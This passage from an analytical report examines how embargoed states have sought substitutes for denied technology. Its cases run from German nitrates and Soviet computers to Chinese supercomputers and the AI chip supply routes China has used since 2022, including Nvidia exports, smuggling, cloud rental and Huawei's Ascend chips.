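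| Oil, South Africa, from 1973 | Petrol from coal | Six years for the second plant, three for the third | Usable, with state support |

Nitrates are the best case for the claim that embargoes produce substitutes. Germany imported them from Chile for explosives and fertiliser until the British blockade of 1914. The chemical company BASF had opened a plant the year before that made ammonia from air, and it promised the army that it would add the step of converting ammonia to nitric acid. It was delivering by May 1915. After the war the process spread around the world and ruined much of Chile's nitrate industry. However, Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had developed it in peacetime to make fertiliser, when people expected Chile's deposits to run low. The blockade sped up construction and supplied a customer that didn't mind the price. Even so, there was too little nitrogen for both shells and farms,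 and German harvests suffered.

Petrol from coal also began as a commercial project, when oil looked scarce in the 1920s. New oil fields then made it uneconomic, but the Nazi government kept it going with price guarantees and, after 1936, a large building programme to prepare for war, so Germany was developing the substitute before it faced an embargo. By early 1944 the plants made nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel. Their locations were well known, since the main manufacturer, IG Farben, had been a partner of the American company Standard Oil before the war. When Allied bombers began attacking the plants systematically in May 1944, production of aviation fuel fell by more than 90% within five months.

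South Africa used this German chemistry. Its state company Sasol made its first petrol from coal in 1955, when the country could still buy oil freely. Arab producers cut off sales in 1973, and Iran, by then the main supplier, stopped after its revolution in 1979. Sasol responded by building two much larger plants, which together cost several billion dollars. The embargo covered oil but not the equipment to make a substitute, and an American engineering company managed the construction. South Africa also kept buying crude through traders at a premium. The plants were well known, and guerrillas of the African National Congress sabotaged them in 1980.

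The clearest failures were in rubber. German chemists made methyl rubber during the First World War, but motorists went back to natural rubber as soon as ships could bring it. Buna, a later synthetic rubber, was far better and by 1943 met most of Germany's needs. But IG Farben also used prisoners as forced labour to build a giant Buna works beside the Auschwitz concentration camp. At least ten thousand of them died, and the works never produced any rubber.

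### The substitutes nobody remembers

All of these cases come from a biased sample. Historians write about the ammonia process because it changed the world, and far less about the replacements that a ministry funded for five years and dropped. A government considering an embargo wants to know how often a state that loses a supply finds a working substitute. A list of famous substitutes cannot be used to estimate this, because it leaves out the states that failed, smuggled the original good or managed without it.

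Iraq's failures are unusually well documented, along with its partial successes, because inspectors seized or received hundreds of thousands of pages of its records. Electromagnetic separation and centrifuges made progress. Diffusion ended in 1989, laser enrichment made little progress, and chemical enrichment was only approaching the pilot stage when the war began. Iraq also let a project for a home-built reactor lapse in 1988 for lack of resources. It failed to make satisfactory graphite and went back to buying it abroad. After about a decade, none of its six routes to bomb material had produced enough for one bomb. This is the record of a single country whose work was interrupted by war, so it does not establish a success rate.

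The history can also be biased in the opposite direction, because it omits any substitute that a state developed in secret and nobody discovered. Outsiders learned of Iraq's separators because Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and of South Africa's bombs because its government chose to disclose them. Even then, much of the evidence did not last. Kelley, who took part in the 1993 visits to South Africa, reports that the IAEA lost most of its detailed records and that a clerk destroyed some of the remainder in 2009. Famous successes make substitution look more common than it is, and the absence of undiscovered programmes makes it look easier to detect than it is.

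### What carries over to chips

The working substitutes drew on science that existed before the embargo. The ammonia plant was already running in 1914, Sasol had two decades of practice, and Iraq used American data from the 1940s. This makes it unlikely that China would suddenly turn to an unknown kind of computer, and more plausible that it would revive a half-developed one. Most of the substitutes also depended on foreign goods or expertise. Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks concludes that Iraq's separator programme would have needed imports to continue and grow, even after it had learned to build most of the parts.

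Iraq also shows that a technique can escape notice without being new or small. Its separators used a method that was half a century old, filled large buildings and consumed a lot of power. Monitors missed them because the monitors' lists and inspection rights were designed for other methods. An unusual AI chip might likewise go unnoticed because no rule mentioned it, even if its data centre were in plain view.

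The comparison with chips is weakest on performance. A bomb needs a fixed amount of material, which Iraq set at 15 kilograms for its design, and the amount that was enough in 1945 was still enough in 1990. Uranium also accumulates, so a slow plant eventually produces enough. The computing requirement for frontier AI keeps rising. Suppose a country took six years to bring an alternative processor into production, as long as Sasol took with its second plant, which used chemistry it already knew. Over that time, conventional chips would become five to eight times better value at the pace that Sastry and colleagues report. The compute used to train notable models would grow about 4,000-fold at its past rate, or 64-fold if growth slowed to one doubling a year. An alternative processor that matched today's chips would by then be well behind, and the country would need enormous numbers of them.

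Inefficiency is also a bigger handicap in AI than in uranium enrichment. South Africa could use 200 times as much electricity as a centrifuge plant because it needed only a few hundred kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. A computer as capable as Amazon's 25-megawatt cluster but 200 times less efficient would need 5,000 megawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. A far substitute that performs badly is therefore much less dangerous in AI than it was in Iraq, and monitors can tolerate missing a small one.

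This reassurance applies only to a country trying to keep up with the frontier. A country that wanted a particular capability, such as a model good enough to find flaws in an enemy's software, would have a fixed target, and better algorithms might let it reach that target on mediocre hardware after some years.

Monitors of AI hardware would also have no equivalent of the swabs that nuclear inspectors took from buildings. Every enrichment method uses uranium, so a swab can reveal traces of it whatever machine the owner used. The closest signs of computing are electricity use and heat, but some of the alternative chips could use less electricity and so give off less heat.

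## Computing under embargo from the Cold War to 2021

Western governments restricted computer exports during the Cold War too. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed official approval. After the Cold War the American rules concentrated on the fastest machines and on buyers in China, Russia, India and a few dozen other countries. The Soviet Union, India and China responded by building computers at home. How these cases compare with China's position today depends on whether the countries caught up, whether they moved away from conventional digital hardware, and whether their machines evaded the rules or went unnoticed by outside observers.

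### Why the Soviet bloc copied IBM

In the 1960s Soviet factories produced several lines of computers that could not run one another's programs. Western customers had the same trouble until 1964, when IBM introduced the System/360, a family of small to large mainframes that all ran the same software. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) compares its effect to that of the IBM PC 17 years later. Soviet planners wanted a similar family. A copy of the System/360, unlike a new domestic design, could run IBM's operating systems and the programs that IBM's customers had already written. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the best Soviet computers, and some of his colleagues opposed copying IBM but lost the argument. Existing software likewise keeps many AI developers on Nvidia's CUDA today.

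The project, called Ryad ("series"), began as a Soviet programme in 1967, and Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined in 1969. The CIA thought the final decision to follow IBM came that year, after work on some models had begun. Customers received the first machines in about 1972, seven years after IBM's first deliveries, and by then IBM was selling the next generation. Planners hoped to have 35,000 Ryad computers running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980, but the bloc built little more than 15,000 over the life of the series, which lasted into the 1990s.

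Even the copies needed Western help. A paper by the CIA's Office of Economic Research, apparently from the early 1970s, noted that the United States, France, Britain and Japan had supplied machinery for key Ryad components. The Soviet Union had also acquired much Western equipment for making integrated circuits, despite CoCom. But good machinery did not guarantee output. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes a complete factory that a Japanese company built in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a radiation-resistant type that suited military systems. The factory could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of capacity, because the Soviet metals were poor. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory in the year it handed the factory over.

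### How far behind the Soviet Union was

In the early 1950s Lebedev's BESM was one of the fastest computers in Europe. By late 1984 the CIA put the American lead over the Soviet Union at three to five years in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and about a decade in magnetic disks. It expected the gap to widen slightly through the rest of the 1980s. Its analysts compared the dates on which each side first delivered civilian products that did the same job. Counting quality and quantity would have added at least several years to the lead. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

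Copying made some delay unavoidable because Soviet engineers could not start until the original was on sale. The American microprocessors they copied were four to seven years old when the Soviet versions appeared. Soviet factories were another constraint. Many of the 20 Soviet microprocessor types that the CIA identified were "bit-slice" devices, which divide the arithmetic among several small chips because one large chip is harder to make. Some were made with processes for which Western and Japanese companies considered the bit-slice approach inefficient.

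The embargo probably lengthened a Soviet lag in computing that would have been large anyway, though nobody can say by how many years. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) judged the control of fast computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations" in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study that the Commerce Department paid for. They knew of few cases in which a hostile state had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. Most of the causes the CIA listed for the lag were problems with Soviet institutions: rigid planning, secrecy that led institutes to duplicate one another's work, production quotas that mattered more than quality, and officials who feared that computers would loosen their control of information. But the CIA also thought that future Soviet progress depended heavily on acquiring Western and Japanese technology, legally or illegally.

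Soviet copies of American hardware were easier to monitor because CIA analysts could date them against the originals. The analysts worked largely from Soviet catalogues and open literature, but they could not tell whether any fielded Soviet weapon contained a microprocessor.

### Ternary, Elbrus and optical computing

Soviet engineers also had original ideas. Nikolai Brusentsov built the Setun at Moscow State University in 1958, a computer that used balanced ternary numbers. Each digit is −1, 0 or +1 and carries log₂3, or about 1.58, bits of information, so numbers need fewer digits than in binary, and negative numbers need no separate sign. Soviet industry made about 50 Setuns and stopped in 1965. The design was elegant, but other computers and later chips were binary.

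Elbrus, a series of multiprocessor machines from Lebedev's institute, was a more serious rival to Western designs. Its hardware kept track of the type of each piece of data, so programmers could work directly in a high-level language. The ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, the most powerful computer that Soviet factories put into series production, reached 94 million floating-point operations per second (megaflops), compared with a peak of 160 for the American Cray-1 of 1976. Goodman and colleagues note that the Soviet high-performance sector tried a wide range of designs but was poor at making usable machines. *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*, a perestroika-era article by Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott, quotes Mikhail Gorbachev calling supercomputers "a top priority". After the Soviet collapse the money ran out. The institute made four units of its last big design in the early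 1990s and then found no paying customers, and the head of the Elbrus programme went to work under contract for the American company Sun Microsystems.

The nearest Soviet parallel to today's worry about photonic chips is optical computing. In 1985 the CIA believed that the Soviet Union was investing heavily in it and gave about even odds of a major breakthrough there or in a similar field. It thought such a breakthrough could overcome some Soviet weaknesses in missile defence and real-time reconnaissance. No optical supercomputer followed, and when Goodman and colleagues described Russian high-performance computing a decade later, they wrote about electronic multiprocessors, more and more of them built from imported chips.

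The CIA's forecast for Soviet optical computing shows how hard it is to assess substitutes that differ greatly from the embargoed chips. The agency could estimate how many years the copied chips lagged behind Western ones, but it had no Western product to compare with optical computers, and its estimate for them was close to 50-50. American laboratories were also working on optical computers in the 1980s, though they faced no embargo, so the Soviet interest is weak evidence that CoCom pushed anyone toward the technology.

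### India's parallel machines

In the 1980s, the United States refused to sell India the more powerful version of the Cray X-MP that it had asked for, but sold a smaller one to the Indian weather service. Popular histories describe this as a refusal to sell India a Cray supercomputer. The sale came with safeguards, which for supercomputers could include round-the-clock surveillance, software that logged activity and limits on who could enter the room. According to Goodman and colleagues, the safeguards made the machine inaccessible to India's scientists, who were also unhappy with the price of foreign supercomputers.

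In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing. India could not manufacture fast processors, so the centre bought ordinary ones and made them work together. The first PARAM, in 1991, used transputers, British microprocessors with built-in links to neighbouring processors. The PARAM 8600 added the Intel i860, an early 64-bit microprocessor, in 1992. With 64 processors it had a peak speed of 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second (gigaflops), about a tenth that of the largest Cray of the time. More than 30 PARAM systems were eventually running in India, Canada, France, Germany, Russia and Britain.

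India did not catch up with the frontier, but it got supercomputing that its own researchers could use. Its substitute was similar to the technology it had been denied, a digital machine built from foreign commercial chips. American restrictions on supercomputers did not cover it because they applied to whole machines, and controls on the parts were too loose to prevent its construction. The machine was also publicly visible, since the centre sold it abroad.

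Russian and Chinese engineers had also concluded that a country that cannot make or buy a fast processor can connect many slow ones, provided that the problem can be divided and programmers do the work of dividing it. By the mid-1990s this was no longer much of an advantage, because Western companies were selling workstations with dozens of processors that outran most machines built in Russia, China or India.

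### A measure made for single machines

These developments made the American rules harder to write, because a government that requires licenses only for powerful computers has to define "powerful". From 1984 the United States and Japan, then the only makers of supercomputers, coordinated sales using a list of about ten named machines. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a definition based on speed, with a threshold of 160 megaflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1. In 1990 CoCom adopted a more general measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

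Exporters calculated a computer's MTOPS rating by multiplying each processor's theoretical operations per second by a word-length factor, 1/3 + W/96, where W is the number of bits in each number. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds. They then added the processors together, counting the first at full value and each further one that shared its memory at 75%. A machine with 16 processors of 500 MTOPS each, all sharing memory, would be rated at 500 + 15 × 375 = 6,125 MTOPS.

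The threshold then had to move constantly.

| Date | Threshold | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | US–Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same definition |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military buyers), 7,000 (civilian) | "Tier 3", about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All tier 3 buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All tier 3 buyers |
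| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All tier 3 buyers |

The highest figure is almost a thousand times the lowest, which is equivalent to doubling about every 13 months. In August 2000 a single mass-market microprocessor could perform at 3,000–4,000 MTOPS, 15 to 20 times the level that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. Officials set the new limit at 28,000 MTOPS, just above the performance of an eight-processor computer that they expected to be on general sale within months.

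Goodman and colleagues tried to give this process a firmer basis. They argued that a control made sense only if an important military task needed a powerful computer, a hostile country could carry out that task, and governments could keep the computer from that country. They therefore looked for a threshold above the performance level that governments could not control and below the level that important military work required. In mid-1995 they put the uncontrollable level at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The most demanding military uses they found began at about 7,000.

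They judged controllability by factors such as a machine's size, price, number sold and sales channels. Silicon Graphics, for example, sold a two-processor computer for $128,000 through dealers. A buyer could add processors until it matched the 18-processor version, which cost $1.2 million, and the company might never know. Manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. By these criteria, a model became uncontrollable roughly two years after it first shipped.

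GAO disputed this conclusion in its 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*. It said that tier 3 countries could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, and that the high-performance computers of Russia, China and India seemed to be of limited capability. It also thought the Stanford study, a main basis for loosening the rules in 1996, had significant limitations. The two positions are partly compatible, since Goodman and colleagues were mostly concerned with American machines that would leak through dealers. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still found hardware controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

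Clusters undermined CTP as a measure more than faster chips did. A cluster is a set of ordinary computers joined by a network, with free software to divide up the work. In 1995 exporters had no approved way to calculate a cluster's CTP, and clusters had no single part that a government could easily withhold. Early clusters had networks 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer, and few programs gained much speed from adding machines beyond about a dozen. They did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and badly on weather prediction.

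Five years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit for a single machine. Clustering added only 10–30% to the cost of the computers. Operating a cluster was harder than building one, but that would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. GAO called the export control system ineffective. Some military work still needed a traditional supercomputer because its calculations could not be divided or its answers were needed quickly.

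GAO also collected twelve ideas for fixing the system. One was to count processors, but experts did not agree on what a processor was. A standard benchmark would tempt designers to optimize for it. Remote monitoring devices needed the buyer's cooperation, the buyer could tamper with them, and they could not show what a computer was calculating. None of the three measures that the Commerce Department's advisers had studied dealt with clusters. Controlling the networking equipment used to build clusters also seemed unworkable, because factories around the world made it.

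In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. The formula multiplies a machine's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations by 0.9 if the machine has vector processors and by 0.3 if it doesn't. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and the supercomputers that used them did much better on some important military problems than their peak speed suggested. Machines above 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second) needed a licence, which meant a peak speed above 0.83 teraflops for a vector machine and above 2.5 for any other.

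The bureau justified the limit partly by pointing to Chinese clusters of commodity parts that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. In effect, it stopped trying to control ordinary processors and kept the rules for special machines that a few companies made. GAO objected again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the government had not given Congress all the analysis the law required. Two rule texts reposted by the website Visual Compliance, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, show that the limit rose after international meetings in 2009 and 2015.

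APP ignored arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits because such operations had inflated the old scores. Neural networks mostly use shorter numbers, so APP measured AI hardware poorly, and the 2022 chip rules used a different metric. Each formula suited the computers and military problems of its time but became outdated when engineers found another way to assemble computing power.

### China's supercomputers and the 2015 refusal

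In the 1980s and 1990s China tried both to build its own supercomputers and to connect Western microprocessors. Its National University of Defense Technology began work in 1978 on a machine modelled on the Cray-1, which passed its tests in 1983, and at least a dozen other institutes tried the second approach. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues found that Chinese industry could neither build competitive supercomputers nor import the advanced ones it needed. China made progress by using commodity chips. In 2010 the university's Tianhe-1A, with Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators, topped the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. Its successor, Tianhe-2, led the list from June 2013 with 80,000 Intel chips and a speed of 33.9 petaflops (33,900 teraflops).

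American limits on whole computers could hardly stop this, because the university bought chips instead, which left it dependent on Intel. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university and three supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which requires licences for sales to named organisations, because it believed the Tianhe machines served nuclear weapons work. In April it became public that the department had refused Intel permission to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2 to about 100 petaflops.

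The university replaced Intel's accelerator chips with its own design, the Matrix-2000, and kept the machine's existing Intel processors. The upgraded machine appeared on the Top500 list in June 2018, two to three years later than planned, with a peak speed of 101 petaflops and a measured speed of 61. The clearest estimate of the refusal's effect is that it delayed one large computer by a few years and gave China a domestic accelerator.

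People more often cite the Sunway TaihuLight, in the city of Wuxi, which took first place on the Top500 list in June 2016 with processors designed in China. It ran at 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2, and used less power, about 15 megawatts. Work on it began before the refusal 14 months earlier, since that is too short a time to design such a processor and build 40,960 of them into a computer. An earlier Sunway machine with domestic processors had been running since 2011. Many commentators still read the TaihuLight as China's answer to the refusal, which may have helped the project's supporters argue for more money.

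TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, has 260 cores, 256 of which do nearly all the arithmetic. Each of these 256 cores has 64 kilobytes of fast memory. Programmers must move data in and out of it themselves, which most processors do automatically. Leaving out the hardware that automates this saved space and power, and helped the chip reach 3.06 teraflops at a modest clock speed.

Memory was the weak point. Each processor could fetch 136.5 gigabytes a second from ordinary DDR3 memory, so at full speed it did about 22 operations in the time one byte took to arrive, or roughly 180 for each 64-bit number. Unless a program reused each number many times, the cores had to wait for data. Intel's Xeon Phi of the same year had about the same peak speed, but its stacked memory was at least three times as fast.

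TaihuLight reached 74% of its peak speed on Linpack, the Top500 test, which solves a dense system of equations and reuses its data heavily. On HPCG, which imitates the irregular memory traffic of many scientific programs, it managed 0.37 petaflops, or 0.3% of its peak, while the much smaller Tianhe-2 managed 0.58. Skilled programmers could get more out of the machine with a great deal of work on one program. A Chinese team won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the field's main award, with an atmosphere simulation that ran at about 8 petaflops, though that was still only 6% of peak. The chip was also no faster on 32-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones, which made it a poor choice for training neural networks.

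On the headline measure, China had overtaken the United States, using a conventional digital chip with an unusual design. No American licence applied to the finished processor, but outsiders knew its core count, memory and power consumption because its owners published them and entered the machine in an international ranking.

That openness did not last. In April 2021 the Commerce Department added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, including the Wuxi centre and the Sunway chip's designers. TSMC stopped taking orders from Phytium, another of the seven, whose processors it had been making. Later that year Western specialists reported that China had two machines running at more than 1,000 petaflops, a speed that no American computer officially reached until 2022. China had entered neither in the Top500, and the specialists suspected that it wanted to avoid further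 sanctions. One was a new Sunway system that reportedly drew about 35 megawatts, so its power supply would have been hard to conceal. Its processor had gained fast 16-bit arithmetic, which neural networks use. Foreigners learned this from papers by Chinese researchers, who used the machine to win that year's Gordon Bell Prize.

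## What Chinese AI developers did after 2022

The Entity List had cut off Chinese supercomputing centres one by one, but the October 2022 rule covered every buyer in China, including companies that would soon want thousands of chips for language models. These companies bought the best Nvidia chips the rules still allowed, got banned ones from smugglers and rented others abroad. They also moved some work to Chinese chips and redesigned their models to need less arithmetic.

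Analysts compare these sources of supply in H100-equivalents (H100e), a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. The measure overrates chips with poor software and underrates chips with fast memory. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic output and rented capacity to reach about 2.7 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million, though its author warned that both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

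### Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, which matched the arithmetic speed of its best chips but had slower links between chips. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. BIS had restricted both chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of an H100's speed but reads its memory somewhat faster, so its H100e figure understates its usefulness for serving models.

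According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research institute Epoch AI, China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before Washington restricted them in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then limited H20 imports. Since then, China's legal supply of Nvidia chips has depended on both governments.

The H200, which American rules have allowed case by case since January 2026, is a much better chip. It has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that it is almost ten times over the performance threshold in the rules. Chips of that generation still run some of America's largest AI data centres. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on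 Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The comparison is meant as a warning about loose licensing, and nobody has shown that sales on that scale took place.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has probably given China more computing power than the H20 has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

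The estimate uses two methods. The first starts with chips that disappeared on the way to their official buyers. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 282,000 H100e of such chips, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of them. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The other involves Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips but had only about 86,000 at the sites Nvidia catalogued. To allow for undiscovered cases, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

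The second estimate, about 700,000 H100e, comes from multiplying the number of dealers inside China by what each sells in a year. Journalists can find and interview these dealers because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Some of the same cases appear in both estimates, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Customs records are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

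Smuggled servers often resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. Smuggling also depends on a few large channels, so one successful investigation can close off much of the supply.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually get the newest Nvidia chips legally by renting them in another country. In 2026, Chinese firms remotely used foreign chips equivalent to about one million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output of AI chips that year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report on a South China Morning Post article, gives the one-million figure and the article's projection of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

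Cloud providers had plenty of computing power to rent out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent commercially. Prices and data-protection rules affected how much Chinese developers rented, but the main limit was legal permission.

The projection for 2027 predates the November rule on remote access. According to Rhodium Group, the rule also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia. On 23 November the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. If officials enforce these measures, Chinese developers could lose their largest source of new chips within months, though it is hard to catch a company that rents out chips and hides a customer's nationality.

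### Chinese chips on older tools

Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company on the US Entity List since 2019, designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. It made about 800,000 in 2025 and should make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia is expected to ship. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips and compete with Huawei for scarce memory.

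Those production figures overstate what Chinese factories can do on their own. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Speakers in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* say TSMC also made many of the processors in the earlier 910B, and that those processors reached China illegally.

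Memory is the tightest limit. Before the US export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, had only begun to produce HBM in quantity. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips therefore use slower memory. Huawei intends these chips for reading the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It saves its HBM for chips that write the answer, because the model has to reread its weights for every new word.

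If Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, it would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers would cost over $40 billion and raise the share to about 11%. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18% of Nvidia's projected 2028 output.

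The next problem is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, the share of chips with none is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a 665-square-millimetre die (a single piece of silicon) would work 14% of the time, and a 400-square-millimetre die 30% of the time. Those are roughly the die sizes of the 910C and its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei shrank the die as it moved from TSMC to SMIC, China's leading chip factory, probably to improve yield. But a smaller die does less arithmetic, and Huawei's product lost computing power when the company lost access to Taiwanese factories. The new chip has about half the computing power of an H100, while *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates the old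 one at about 0.76 of an H100.

SMIC's yields are low partly because it has no extreme-ultraviolet machines. It prints fine patterns in several passes with older lithography, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects in each layer. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's 2026 chips. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

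Software limits what developers can do with the chips they have. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, called CANN, is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* called the Chinese software environments bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicted that developers would keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them. This could change as laboratories that must use Ascend find bugs that Huawei can then fix. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

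### Larger systems of weaker chips

Like the builders of Soviet, Indian and Chinese supercomputers, Huawei makes up for slow processors by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips through a very fast network. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 across 16 racks, and a system planned for the end of 2026 would join 8,192. Huawei's racks exchange data as light through optical links, but the chips still compute electronically.

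All the chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's 8,192-chip system, data going to a distant chip must pass through shared links that may be congested. Programmers therefore have to place tasks that exchange a lot of data on nearby chips, and how well this works depends on the model. It suits models split into many specialised parts, since these parts mostly send one another tiny messages. Huawei does not publish the figures outsiders need to judge the network properly, such as how much data can cross between the two halves of the system at once.

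Many weak chips also use more electricity than a few strong ones with the same total computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses about 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The 20,000 H100s in the Amazon cluster would draw about 1.25 kilowatts each, not counting networking and storage. China has abundant electricity, so the extra consumption is mostly a matter of cost.

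### Models that need less arithmetic

Chinese developers have also cut the computing their models use per word. Kyle Chan described three methods in testimony to a House committee in April 2026.

- Mixture of experts: the model has many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them at a time, roughly one in eighteen.
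- Sparse attention: a standard model compares each word with every earlier word, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. DeepSeek's version uses a cheap first pass to pick out the earlier words that matter and makes the full comparison only with those. Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, has adopted it.
- Hybrid linear attention: Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, replaces many of the comparisons with a running summary of fixed size. Doubling the text then roughly doubles the work in those layers, and the model can handle texts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

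If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips should lead developers to methods like these. But mixture of experts came from Western research, and American laboratories also want to save money on computing, so the embargo probably increased the effort rather than starting it. Because the Chinese companies publish much of their work, American developers can use the same ideas on far more chips.

### The compute gap

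The ratio between American and Chinese computing power depends on what one counts.

| What is compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI compute sold since 2022 | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China | Epoch AI |
| Ownership at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the world total | Epoch AI |
| Output in 2026 | Nvidia makes about 25 times as much as Huawei | Epoch AI |
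| Largest single site | SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much as Horinger | Cottier and Bye |

Counting smuggled chips, which were about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, would raise the Chinese companies' share from 5% to around 8%, closer to the 10% figure. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a wider gap in output, with Huawei making 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

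Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's computing capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, which show how much heat the buildings can get rid of and so how much power the computers inside can use. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. Their estimate was 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They searched for larger Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Even if Horinger were at the top of the interval, Colossus 2 in Tennessee would be about eight times larger.

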